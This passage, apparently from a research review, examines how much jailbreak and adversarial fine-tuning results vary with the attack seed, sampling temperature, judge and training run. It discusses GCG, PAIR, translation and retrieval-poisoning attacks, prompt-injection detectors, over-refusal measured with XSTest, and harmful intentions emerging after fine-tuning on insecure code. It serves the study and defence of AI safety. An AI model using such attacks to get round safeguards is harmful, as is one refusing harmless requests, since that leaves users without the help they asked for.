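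It is less clear what the five seeds changed. The researchers write that the repeats cover both GCG's search and the sampling of answers, but they call the seeds "generation seeds". Another of their experiments also suggests that they did not run new searches against the defended models. On the defended Mistral model, the average success rate across the five seeds was 5.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. When the researchers optimised new suffixes against that model, GCG succeeded on 38% of requests. For the defended Guanaco model, the corresponding rates were 46% and 82%. The five runs probably reused suffixes from the original models. If so, their small error bars apply to a weaker attack and are little guide to how much results would vary between new searches.

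The single-run results in the same paper also vary more than expected from the repeated runs. For the original Llama 3 model, they range from 16% to 28%. The researchers attribute such discrepancies to seed variation of up to 4.8 points, but that figure is the standard deviation for Mistral, not Llama 3. The 28% result is almost three Llama 3 standard deviations above that model's five-seed average. Differences in setup between the experiments may have contributed to the spread.

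All these GCG results come from attacks that find or use a suffix for each request. Luck matters more when many requests share one suffix. Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated a search for a shared suffix with three seeds. With each seed, they optimised one suffix on ten requests together and ten suffixes on one request each, then compared how widely the suffixes worked. On Llama 3.1, at least one of the ten single-request suffixes worked more widely than the jointly optimised one with two of the seeds, but none did with the third, so a group that used one seed could have reported either result.

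For attacks that reuse a prompt across requests, researchers can estimate the variation by resampling whole searches. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) does this for PAIR. Each search with a given attacker model and seed produces one best attack, which the researchers try on 60 test items. To simulate a rerun, they sample both the searches and the test items with replacement, and they repeat this 10,000 times. Resampling whole searches accounts for the luck shared by all results that use the same attack, but it can't reveal outcomes that none of the original searches produced.

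Small spreads also occur outside jailbreaking. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026) studies attacks that plant documents in a search collection so that a chatbot refuses to answer ordinary questions. Over five runs, the main attack had a standard deviation of 1.4 to 2.7 points, depending on the model and dataset. The standard deviation for an older attack that changes randomly chosen tokens averaged 4.2 points, about twice as much. Two other attacks had a standard deviation of zero, one because it is deterministic and the other because the researchers reused its seed.

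Attack success rates near 100% have little room to vary between runs. For example, *SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026) reports 98.6% ± 1.1 points over five seeds for an attack that samples suffixes from a trained generator.

### What repeated attacks cannot show about retraining

These experiments attack fixed models, so they can help estimate V_attack and V_rest but not V_train. The three runs against CAT show that one released model's score can range from 40% to 70%, but they don't show what a newly trained model would score.

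Attack noise also makes differences between trained models harder to detect. Suppose we attack two equally robust models once each, and the measured rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 15 points, as the at-least-one rate did on CAT. The difference between the two models' measured rates then has a standard deviation of about 21 points. A group that trains with several seeds but attacks each model only once could easily mistake this noise for an effect of training.

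This weakens one of the clearest discrepancies in the published record, the 27.5-point gap between the released and retrained LAT models. The p-value of about 0.01 for that gap accounted only for chance variation in the results of individual requests. If attack results on the LAT models vary as much between runs as those on CAT, the gap is 1.3 standard deviations, which is unremarkable. The two models clearly differ on other tests, but confirming a difference in robustness would require repeated attacks on both.

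Reusing one set of finished attack prompts on every trained model would remove the noise from the prompt search, but it would also weaken the attack. In *MIXAT*, prompts that PAIR had found on the undefended Zephyr model succeeded on 15% of requests against the retrained CAT model, compared with 55% for prompts found on the CAT model itself.

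## Experiments that repeat only the answer and the verdict

To separate randomness in the answers and verdicts from randomness in the attack, researchers can keep the model and prompt fixed and resample only the answer, or keep the answer fixed as well and repeat only the judging. Both experiments take far less compute than rerunning the attack, so researchers can repeat them many more times.

### Sending the same request again

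In *The Instability of Safety*, Erik Larsen sent 876 unaltered harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Larsen counted a request as flipping if its answers did not all get the same label.

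Averaged across the models, 7.8% of requests flipped over the five seeds at temperature 0, and 19.4% did at temperature 1. The rate at temperature 1 ranged from 12.6% for Gemma 3 12B to 23.6% for Llama 3.1 8B.

These flip rates overstate how much a success rate varies. A request counts as flipped if even one of its five labels differs from the others, and changes in opposite directions partly cancel out in the success rate. Many flips are also only between refusal and partial compliance. Over all 20 answers to each request, 24.9% of requests flipped, but only 11.4% did if partial compliance counts as refusal.

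A more informative measure is how often one answer gets the same label as the majority of the five. For Llama 3.1 8B, this happened 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. If answers to different requests vary independently, the temperature 1 figure implies that the success rate would vary across resamples with a standard deviation of at most about 3 percentage points for 100 requests and 5 for 40.

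Consistency also depended on the kind of request, and labels were least consistent for requests for copyrighted text. For 89% of these requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label, compared with 22% of requests about hacking. *MIXAT* leaves out copyright requests, which probably makes its results vary less.

Larsen also reports that an attacker needs a median of two expected tries to get a fully compliant answer, which corresponds to a model that complies about half the time. This median covers only the 454 combinations of request and model, out of 3,504, in which at least one of the 20 answers complied. In the other 87%, none did. Leaving those out excludes most of the cases in which the model rarely complies, since a request with a 1% chance of success per try has an 82% chance of yielding nothing in 20 tries.

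Longer series of answers can reveal rarer failures, but the result then depends heavily on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues evaluated their 100 answers to each of 50 unaltered requests in four ways:

| Evaluation | Requests with at least one success in 100 answers |
|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B, a language model, following written scoring rules | 50% |
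| Informal manual review | about 42% |

The phrase search counts any answer, even incoherent text, as a success if it contains no listed refusal phrase. By this measure, the success rate rose from 0% with one answer per request to 100% with a hundred, without any attack.

The manual review's count of about 21 successful requests is the closest to the model judge's 25. The manual review is weak evidence, because one author judged success by subjective criteria. The paper is also unclear about whether the model judge scored all 100 answers or only one that another scorer had picked. If it scored only one, its 50% success rate could be too low. Still, both results are far above the 0% that the model judge gave for a single answer, so repetition clearly exposed some real failures.

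### What temperature changes

*MIXAT* tests the effect of temperature on a version of Llama-3-8B adversarially fine-tuned with MixAT. The researchers attacked the model with GCG and sampled ten answers per prompt at each temperature. As the temperature rose, the average success rate barely changed, but the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer among the ten increased.

A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Suppose 9 of 40 prompts always produce a harmful answer at temperature 0 and the rest never do. The average rate and the at-least-one rate are then both 22.5%. If 18 prompts each succeed half the time at temperature 1 and the rest never do, the average is still 22.5%, but the at-least-one rate is 45%.

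The effect of sampling more answers can differ greatly between models. In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on 100 HarmBench requests and sampled up to 50 answers to each finished prompt at temperature 0.7. Two of their four target models had extra defences. One used circuit breakers, which make a model's output degenerate when it starts to produce harmful content. The other used "deep alignment", which trains a model to return to refusing even after it has begun to comply.

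| Target model | ASR with one answer | ASR with 50 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B with deep alignment | 4% | 52% |

The two defended models look equally robust with one answer per request, but with 50 answers one is almost five times as vulnerable as the other. Of the two undefended models, Gemma is less vulnerable than Llama with one answer and more vulnerable with 50. The 8-point gap between them at 50 answers could be chance, since there were only 100 requests, but chance can't explain why Gemma's rate rose by 67 points while Llama's rose by 42.

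Raising the temperature makes a model more dangerous only up to a point. When Beyer, Scholten and colleagues sent Llama 3.1 8B each unaltered request 1,000 times, the at-least-one rate peaked near temperature 1, then dropped sharply as the answers became incoherent. In Larsen's study, the average rate of full compliance was lowest (3.0%) at temperature 1, possibly also because the answers became incoherent.

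Greedy decoding is a fair control when researchers are testing whether something other than sampling has changed the model's top answer. For example, they could send the same prompts to a model before and after changing its chat template. Any difference beyond rounding effects would then come from the template. Greedy decoding also suits testing a product that runs at temperature 0.

Deterministic decoding hides how close each request is to the opposite outcome. A prompt with a 40% chance of a harmful answer under sampling and one with a 0.01% chance may both get a refusal every time under greedy decoding. Nguyen and colleagues therefore accept deterministic decoding as a control, but not as the only test of a model that people normally use with sampling.

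### Verdicts that change when the judge reads again

A judge's temperature strongly affects how often it repeats its verdict on the same answer, a measure that *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) calls repeated-trial reliability. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but sometimes only 70% of the time at temperature 1. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 scored answers three times at temperature 0 and gave 94% of them the same score every time.

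Larsen's experiment also measures the judge's noise, because all five greedy answers were identical for 643 requests to Llama 3.1 and 154 requests to Qwen 2.5. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku at temperature 1, gave mixed labels to the identical answers for 1 of those Llama requests and 9 of the Qwen requests. It therefore caused at least 9 of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature 0. If it was equally inconsistent on Qwen's other answers, its noise alone would produce about 51 flips. This may help explain why Larsen's flip rate at temperature 0 is so much higher than the 0.51% of labels that changed in Kadadekar's batching experiment, though Larsen's five answers per request also give more chances for a change than Kadadekar's two.

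Noise in the judge's verdicts is usually a minor problem for a success rate based on one answer per request. Across all temperatures, the judge gave different verdicts on 3.6% of pairs of identical Qwen answers. At that rate, if the same 100 answers were judged repeatedly, the success rate would vary with a standard deviation of at most 1.3 points. Even with a judge that repeats its verdict only 70% of the time, the standard deviation would be about 4 points, slightly less than the error from the choice of 100 requests when the success rate is near 50%. Averaging five verdicts per answer would more than halve either figure.

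### Verdicts that are wrong every time

A judge can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that most judges scored essays reliably after a single reading, but each was too harsh or too lenient in its own way. Repeating the scoring makes such an estimate more precise without removing the bias.

Such errors distort comparisons when they are more common for some attacks than others. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded in 96% of cases and ranked first of eight attacks when scored by phrase search, but succeeded in 2.7% and ranked last when scored by the model judge. Many of the answers contained no refusal because the model had only translated the request back into English. Repeating the phrase search on those answers would always give the same result.

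Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges on a much larger scale, using the classifier that comes with HarmBench and the small fine-tuned judge from StrongREJECT, another jailbreak benchmark. They applied both to 5,269,564 answers from ten attacks on 25 models. StrongREJECT's judge consistently gave lower success rates, as its stricter definition of success would suggest. The gap varied, reaching 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models (apparently percentage points), so the choice of judge can change rankings. It varied even among four models fine-tuned from the same Mistral 7B model, so comparisons of fine-tuned defences may also depend on the judge.

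The comparison has no human labels, so it can't show which judge was right. It also counts a request as a success if any answer during the attack was judged harmful, so small disagreements over single answers can add up to large gaps between the judges' success rates.

In another example, Beyer and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests, and human labels changed the conclusion. According to an automated judge, o1 answered safely 87.5% of the time and Claude 78.9%, a significant difference (p = 0.004). Human reviewers put the rates at 92% and 90%, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.38). The judge's rates were too low for both models, but the error for Claude was more than twice as large.

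*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides the most pessimistic evidence on judge accuracy. It collected human labels for 6,642 answers by four undefended models to five kinds of attack, including plain requests. On a subset of 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, four judges were right only slightly more often than chance. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy on answers to plain requests was 45% for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a larger Gemma model. Combining judges didn't help much, because they often agreed on the wrong verdict.

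These figures come from unusually difficult answers, so they don't show that judges are near chance in an ordinary test. The researchers labelled only answers that StrongREJECT's judge had flagged as harmful, which removed nearly all the plain refusals, the easy cases. Every harmless answer in the balanced subset was therefore one that this judge had got wrong, and other judges may well make the same mistake. If a judge labels 900 plain refusals correctly and is right on 57% of 100 difficult answers, its overall accuracy is 95.7%.

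The difficult answers still matter most, because the success rate is a count of flagged answers. Human reviewers considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers harmful, or 22%. (The paper's text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers, but its counts and its description of the scores support 22%.) The researchers corrected for this by multiplying the success rate by the share of flagged answers that were truly harmful. On Gemma 3 1B, Best-of-N then fell from the most successful attack to the least. The correction is too severe for a request with several flagged answers, since only one of them has to be harmful for the attack to succeed.

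Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, reports more favourable results. On 400 human-labelled answers, including refusals, the HarmBench classifier was right 88.3% of the time and the best of six judges 92.3%. On 330 answers without refusals, the best judge reached 95.2%. So judges can do well on non-refusals that were not selected for having fooled a judge. But a judge that called all 330 answers harmless would have been right 78% of the time. One weaker judge was right 85.5% of the time, yet more than a third of the answers it flagged were harmless.

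Neither human-labelled study covers adversarially fine-tuned models. Beyer and colleagues cite a finding from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* that judges wrongly flag answers from circuit-breaker models more often than answers from ordinary models. Researchers therefore have to measure this error separately for each defence.

### False positives over many tries

Small differences in a judge's errors grow when an attack has many chances to trigger them. Take two defended models that never give a harmful answer. The first refuses plainly, and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of its answers. The second gives vague, evasive answers, and the judge wrongly flags 2% of them. If the errors are independent, the formula for K tries gives these measured success rates:

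| Tries per request | Plain refusals | Evasive answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 25 | 2.5% | 40% |
| 90 | 8.6% | 84% |

The true failure rate is zero throughout. Running the attack with more seeds would only give a more precise estimate of the second model's incorrect failure rate, which is 84% after 90 tries.

A second verdict helps only if the judge's mistakes vary between readings of the same answer. If every evasive answer has an independent 2% chance of being flagged as harmful at each reading, requiring two harmful verdicts reduces the error to 0.04% per answer, and the measured rate after 90 tries falls from 84% to 3.5%. If the judge instead misreads the same 2% of evasive answers every time, the second verdict repeats the first and the rate stays at 84%.

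This example also shows that judge noise doesn't always average out. When one harmful verdict is enough for an attack to count as a success, random judge errors raise the measured success rate, and repeating the whole attack doesn't remove that bias. Researchers have to judge the flagged answers again before counting them.

Only an independent check can reveal the judge's consistent errors. Beyer and colleagues suggest reading about 100 answers by hand for every new attack or defence. If an attack stops at the first flagged answer, reading all the flagged answers is often less work. With 40 requests and a success rate of 20%, there are eight to read. Researchers should also read a sample of the unflagged answers to find harmful ones that the judge missed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first, because a later one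 may be harmful even if the first was not.

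## Experiments that train the model again

All the repetitions described so far start from a finished model. To learn whether a method would produce a similar model a second time, researchers have to run the training again, changing only the seed.

### Three MixAT models from one recipe

In *MIXAT*, the researchers trained Zephyr-7B three times with their own method, MixAT, attacked each resulting model on 40 HarmBench requests, and measured how helpful each one remained.

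| | First training | Second training | Third training | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success of PAIR | 2.5% | 0.0% | 7.5% | 3.8 points |
| Success of GCG | 10.0% | 12.5% | 7.5% | 2.5 |
| At-least-one success rate | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0.0 |
| Harmless XSTest requests answered | 88.4% | 74.0% | 62.8% | 12.8 |
| Simple harmless questions answered | 97.5% | 97.5% | 95.0% | 1.4 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 64.4% | 63.8% | 64.2% | 0.3 |

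The three models look very similar in attack success. PAIR succeeded on one, none and three of the 40 requests, and GCG on four, five and three. Each model had five requests on which at least one attack succeeded. The paper concludes that the training seed matters relatively little except for XSTest.

This goes somewhat further than the data allow for the success rates. Each rate depends on chance in both the training and the attack on that model, and one attack per model can't separate the two. The repeated attacks on a single MixAT model at least give some idea of how much of the variation comes from the attack.

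| | Three trained models, attacked once each | One trained model, attacked three times |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation for PAIR | 3.8 points | 1.4 points |
| Standard deviation for GCG | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Standard deviation for at least one success | 0.0 | 2.5 |

If training added much variation, the middle column would be clearly larger than the last. It is larger for PAIR, equal for GCG and smaller for the at-least-one rate. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so even the difference for PAIR would arise about one time in eight if the seed had no effect.

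The three at-least-one rates must be identical partly by luck, because repeating the attack on one model already changes this rate by about one request. With that much noise, three results would match about 9% of the time if the training seed had no effect, and about 2% of the time if it added a standard deviation of 5 points. The match therefore favours a small effect of the training seed but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

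Attacks on MixAT also succeed so rarely that, as with repeated attacks, the success rate has little room to vary. The three models are therefore a poor guide to how much the rate would vary between trainings for a defence such as CAT or LAT, against which attacks have a middling success rate.

### Same robustness, different over-refusal

The XSTest results are much easier to interpret. The three models answered 221, 185 and 157 of the 250 harmless requests. The test involves no attack, the models answered at temperature zero, and the scoring only checks for refusals. Apart from rounding differences, each model should get the same score every time, so the spread comes from training.

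The observed standard deviation of 12.8 points is large. Even if the researchers had drawn new XSTest-like requests for each model, the choice of requests alone would have produced a standard deviation of only about 2.7 points. The true standard deviation is uncertain because there were only three training runs, but the lower end of its 95% interval is about 7 points.

A group that trained MixAT once could therefore have reported that it answers either 88% or 63% of these harmless requests, with the same at-least-one success rate. The main comparison in *MIXAT* appears to use the second model, the middle one of the three, so a lucky seed doesn't explain MixAT's ranking there.

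This variance also appears to weaken some of the paper's other comparisons. A version of MixAT that also trains on GCG suffixes answered 56.4% of the XSTest requests, compared with 74.0% for ordinary MixAT. If both versions vary as much as the three MixAT models did, the difference between one training run of each has a standard deviation of about 18 points, so the 17.6-point gap is weak evidence that adding GCG makes the model refuse too much.

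By the same calculation, the seed alone could produce the 21-point gap in XSTest scores between the released and retrained models in the failed replication of LAT on Llama-3-8B, if LAT is as variable as MixAT. The gap is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed that the two models differed in more than their seeds. The retrained model's 15-point loss on science questions is harder to explain by the seed, since accuracy on multiple-choice questions barely changed between the MixAT seeds.

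*MIXAT* leaves the cause of the XSTest spread to future work. One plausible explanation is that the training gives the model little guidance on harmless requests that sound dangerous. It teaches the model to give one stock refusal to harmful requests and to continue ordinary conversations as before. Requests that only sound dangerous fall between the two, so small differences in training may determine whether the model refuses them. Simple harmless questions are less like harmful requests, which would explain why all three models answered nearly all of them.

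### A sweep with one training per setting

Researchers often train one model at each of several settings of a method to justify the setting they chose. Differences between the results then reflect both the effect of the setting and random variation between training runs. *MIXAT*, for example, reports results for one Zephyr model trained at each of ten mixing ratios. The mixing ratio in MixAT is the probability that a training batch contains persuasive paraphrases instead of the plain requests.

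| Mixing ratio | At-least-one success rate | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22.5% | 57.6% |
| 0.2 | 20.0% | 52.4% |
| 0.3 | 10.0% | 41.2% |
| 0.4 | 12.5% | 59.2% |
| 0.5 | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.6 | 5.0% | 45.6% |
| 0.7 | 20.0% | 62.8% |
| 0.8 | 12.5% | 86.4% |
| 0.9 | 7.5% | 53.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.5% | 93.6% |

The success rate falls to 5% at a ratio of 0.6, jumps to 20% at 0.7 and drops back to 7.5% at 0.9. There is no obvious reason why 60% paraphrases should protect a model four times as well as 70%. In the paper's table, the lowest rate is at 0.6, and the ratio of 0.5 did worse than both of its neighbours, although the paper describes 0.5 and 0.9 as two local optima.

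Chance can explain all of this variation. The eight rates at ratios of 0.3 and above have a standard deviation of 4.6 points. If outcomes on the 40 requests are independent, chance could produce a standard deviation of up to 5.1 points even if the ratio had no effect, without counting variation from the training seed. Even all ten rates together are compatible with a single true rate of about 14%.

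Choosing the best setting from such a table also makes the method look better than it is. Suppose all eight ratios from 0.3 upwards had the same true rate of about 12%, with every request equally likely to succeed. The lowest of the eight measured rates would still average about 5%, which is the rate measured at a ratio of 0.6. The researchers avoided this bias by keeping 0.5 as their default.

The ratio does seem to matter for PAP, the attack that the paraphrases imitate. PAP succeeded on 11 of 160 requests at ratios of 0.1 to 0.4, but on only 1 of 240 at higher ratios. Pooling several settings on each side of a cutoff reveals a trend that no two neighbouring settings could establish.

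A second comparison in the same table also holds despite the noise, for a similar reason. DualAT is a simpler variant that trains on paraphrases and perturbed embeddings separately rather than combining them. The researchers trained it at the same ratios, and its at-least-one rate was higher than MixAT's at eight of the nine ratios from 0.1 to 0.9. The averages are 38% for DualAT and 14% for MixAT. Averaging over nine trainings of each method removes most of the luck of any single run, so a sweep with one run per setting can be fairly good evidence about the methods even when it is weak evidence about the settings.

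The sweep also helps compare over-refusal. *MIXAT* reports XSTest scores for four separately trained CAT versions of Zephyr: the released model, a retrained one, one trained without weight compression and one trained for a shorter time. They answered between 45.6% and 50.8% of the harmless requests. The ten MixAT models averaged 62.6%, so MixAT probably refuses less. But the MixAT models with ratios of 0.3 and 0.6 scored no better than the worst CAT model, so comparing one training run of each method could have suggested the opposite.

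Another ablation tests whether MixAT needs fresh attacks throughout training. In a static version, the researchers generated all the training attacks in advance on the undefended model. The at-least-one rate rose from 15% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 55% on Llama-3-8B. With 40 requests, the increase on Zephyr is four requests, which is too few to be significant in a paired test however the successes overlap. The increase on Llama-3-8B is 12 requests. Together, the results make it plausible that MixAT needs fresh attacks, though each figure comes from a single training run.

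### Adversarially trained classifiers

Retraining takes much less compute when the model is small. In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) trained detectors for prompt injection, an attack in which somebody plants instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read. Each detector estimates the probability that each sentence is malicious and removes the suspicious ones. It consists of a fixed language encoder and a small network on top, and only the small network is trained.

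The researchers made the network more robust by training it further on attacked examples, which were either perturbed numerical representations or paraphrases written by a language model. For each kind, they tried nine weights for the attacked examples and trained with three seeds at every weight, producing 54 networks. They tested each network on two benchmarks, against an attacker that rewrote its injections over six rounds.

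With three seeds per setting, the resulting curve is far easier to read than MixAT's. These are the average success rates of the adaptive attack on AgentDojo, one of the benchmarks, for networks trained on perturbed representations:

| Weight of attacked examples | Attack success rate | Standard deviation over three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 7.6% | 0.4 points |
| 0.005 | 6.6% | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | 4.2% | 0.4 |
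| 0.05 | 2.1% | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 2.2% | 0.6 |

The drop from 7.6% to 4.2% is many times larger than the differences between seeds, but the rise from 1.5% to 2.2% is not, so it is not a sound basis for choosing between the last two weights.

The standard deviation of the adaptive success rate was at most 0.9 points across all settings and both benchmarks. The attacker started over against each detector, so this figure also includes some noise from the attack. The share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when there was no attack varied more, with a standard deviation of up to about 2.2 points.

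These small spreads reflect only the last stage of training, because Liu and colleagues started every adversarial run from the same previously trained network. The three seeds changed only that last stage, three passes over the data. When they repeated that network's original training with four seeds, the share of ordinary tasks completed on AgentDojo had a standard deviation of 4.8 points. A different starting network might have shifted a whole curve, and three seeds of the last stage would not reveal it. The same limit applies to adversarial fine-tuning of chat models, where all seeds normally start from one released model.

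In a smaller comparison, Khan and P trained one of their ordinary fine-tuned models a second time with a different seed. Over 13 families of attacks, the success rate differed by 1.1 points on average. Training is almost the only source of noise in this comparison, because their attacks are fixed edits of the text and their model chooses among options without sampling.

The adversarially fine-tuned models were trained with one seed each. If they vary equally little between seeds, even the modest drop from 25% to 20% for attacks that alter individual characters is larger than seed noise would normally produce. But two training runs with a different recipe are weak evidence for that assumption.

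Neither study is a good basis for expectations about chat models. A detector of this kind makes one decision and is trained directly on the correct answer. A chat model writes hundreds of tokens, and adversarial fine-tuning changes its behaviour on requests that the training didn't cover, as the XSTest scores show.

### Indirect evidence from other fine-tuning

The remaining experiments repeat the training of language models, but not adversarial training. They show how much the seed can affect how likely a model is to answer harmful requests, but they don't show the size of this effect for any defence.

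Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, studied the loss of safety that often follows fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general instruction datasets, with five seeds for each of the four model-dataset pairs, and saved the model after each of five passes over the data. They counted how many of 440 unsafe instructions each saved model carried out.

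The rate varied most for Llama after four passes over one of the datasets, ranging from 73% to 82% depending on the seed. Some of that spread probably comes from sampling, because the researchers give the figures while discussing tests at temperature 0.7, where the model's answers vary even without retraining. If every answer were an independent draw, sampling alone would put the best and worst of five tests about 4.6 points apart on average. A gap of 9 points would then occur about 1% of the time for any one combination, but the researchers picked the widest gap from about 20 combinations, which makes one that large more likely.

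They also tested the models at temperature zero, where differences come from the training seed, but reported that variation only in a graph. So the 9-point range is best read as an upper estimate of the combined effect of seed and sampling in this experiment.

Fine-tuning made every model substantially more harmful than its original, whichever seed was used. Smaller effects were less dependable. A higher temperature raised the average harmfulness of the Llama models, but the ranges across the five seeds overlapped so much that a group using only one seed might have concluded the opposite. Fraser and colleagues also cite two earlier studies that disagree on whether longer fine-tuning makes a model more or less harmful. They note that researchers usually run such experiments once because of the cost, so it is hard to tell whether a disagreement like this reflects more than random variation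 between runs.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports an effect that appeared or not depending on the seed. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it express harmful intentions on unrelated subjects. The new study fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on secure and on insecure code, with two seeds each, and compared how well aligned their answers were on a scale from 0 to 10. A positive number in the table means the model trained on insecure code scored worse.

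| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Two models showed the effect with both seeds, and three showed it with only the second. A study with one seed would have found it in either two or five of the 12 models. The seeds differ a little less than the counts of significant results suggest, because the first seed also gave a positive difference for all three inconsistent models, so the effect may have been too small to detect rather than absent.

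The study's practical advice is to stop training before the misalignment appears, but when to stop also depended on the seed. For Qwen3-235B, the last safe point came after 24 training steps with one seed, when the model had learned 97% of the coding task, and after 12 steps with the other, when it had learned 75%.

Research on tamper resistance, the ability of a model's safeguards to survive later fine-tuning, has similar problems. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) write in *TAMPERBENCH* that unreliable evaluations have already led to contested and overturned conclusions in this field. They test five defended versions of Llama-3-8B, including one trained with LAT, using weights that the original groups published. At least one attack broke each defence while preserving most of the model's abilities. Such a clear failure is unlikely to depend on the seed, but a ranking of the five defences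 would rest on one training run of each.

### One hundred and fifty models with known ancestry

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo et al., 2026) reports the largest experiment on training randomness and jailbreaks. It examines whether a jailbreak's success depends on the model's training data or on the particular run that produced the model.

Chang and colleagues started from 75 published base models with 1 billion parameters each. The models' developers had pretrained them on 25 collections of text, using three seeds per collection. Chang and colleagues gave every base model the same safety training twice, with two seeds that changed only the order of the examples. Each of the resulting 150 models then answered the same 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and a judge recorded how often the model failed to refuse each prompt.

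The researchers compared two kinds of model pairs. In one kind, both models came from the same pretraining run and differed only in the seed of their safety training. In the other, the base models were trained on the same text but with different pretraining seeds. By comparing how similarly the two models in each kind of pair responded, the researchers could separate the effects of the two seeds and the text. They corrected the correlations for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt.

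| | Only the safety-training seed differs | The pretraining seed differs | The pretraining text differs too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of failure rates across prompts | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| Prompts that almost always work on one model and also do on the other | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |
| Leads of 10 to 20 points between two attack templates that reverse | 2.2% | 25.3% | 26.6% |
| Pairs with the same most successful attack template | 67% | 27% | |

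A model's weak points hardly change with a new safety-training seed, but many change with a new pretraining seed. Changing the text as well makes little further difference. In a third of the twin pairs, the two models differed in which of 91 attack templates was most successful. This may overstate how much the twins really differ, because each template had only 5 to 24 prompts and several near the top may have been practically tied.

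Using the same pretraining seed doesn't guarantee the same result either. The researchers pretrained one base model twice more with the original seed, code and data. After safety training, the models from these three runs correlated at only 0.844, much closer to the level for different seeds than to the level for the twins. The two new runs differed this much from each other even though they used the same hardware and software. Rounding differences had evidently grown during the long training runs. Someone who wants to study exactly the same model needs its weights, since the recipe and the seed may not be enough to reproduce it.

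The correlations describe which prompts work, but papers on defences usually report how many work. The text accounted for 49% of the variance between models in this overall failure rate, the pretraining run for 32%, and the safety-training seed for the remaining 19% (95% interval 11% to 37%). Twins can be highly correlated and still differ noticeably in their overall rates, because one can be slightly more likely to answer each prompt.

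The shares can be turned into percentage points. A single model's failure rate differed from the average for its pretraining text by 3.44 points, as a standard deviation. Since the safety-training seed accounts for 19 of the 51 percentage points of variance that the text doesn't explain, its own standard deviation is

√(19/51) × 3.44 ≈ 2.1 points

Sampling the answers contributes almost nothing to this figure, because each model gave more than 64,000 of them. The judge is a larger concern because it missed many refusals. It put the average failure rate at 53%, which a correction based on human labels lowers to 28%. The 2.1 points were calculated from the judge's uncorrected labels and would probably be smaller with perfect ones.

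### What carries over to comparisons of defences

Most papers on adversarial fine-tuning apply all the methods they compare to the same chat model. The defended models then share a pretraining run, so whatever makes that run unusually strong or weak affects every method. To the extent that it affects them equally, it cancels out of the difference between methods. Such a comparison can therefore ignore the 32% share for pretraining but must still account for the 19% share for the later training.

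If a defence varied as much between training runs as the safety training in the twin study, the gap between two methods trained once each would have a chance standard deviation of √2 × 2.1, or about 3 points, even with unlimited requests and no attack noise. A gap of 2 or 3 points would then be almost no evidence that one method is better than the other.

In the study's comparison of pretraining texts, the true differences between texts were about as large as the variation between single models trained on the same text, and comparing one model from each text gave the wrong order 23% of the time. Comparing one model from each of two defences would give the wrong order roughly as often if the true difference between the defences were about as large as their training noise.

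The high correlation between twins also suggests that retraining with a new seed changes a model's general willingness to answer more than it changes which requests succeed. The simple variance formula leaves out a term for requests that are easy against one trained model and hard against another. If this pattern holds for defended models, that term is small.

The 2.1-point figure itself may not apply to adversarial fine-tuning, because the twin study's seeds changed only the order of the examples. Adversarial fine-tuning involves more random choices, and the attacks in each step depend on the model's current weaknesses, so an early difference can change what the model trains on later. The 12.8-point spread in MixAT's XSTest scores shows that at least one property of a defended model can vary far more than the twins did. However, adversarial fine-tuning is usually short, so two copies have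 less time to diverge.

The tests also differ, because all 150 models were given the same fixed prompts, whereas attacks such as GCG and PAIR search separately for prompts that work on each model. A search may find prompts that work equally well on both twins even when a fixed prompt works on only one, or it may add variation of its own.

Variance from pretraining matters when a paper claims that its method works on language models in general. Ten seeds on Zephyr-7B don't measure this variance, because all ten runs start from the same model. *MIXAT* provides stronger evidence for a general claim than its three seeds suggest, because it reports results from training both MixAT and CAT on six different chat models.

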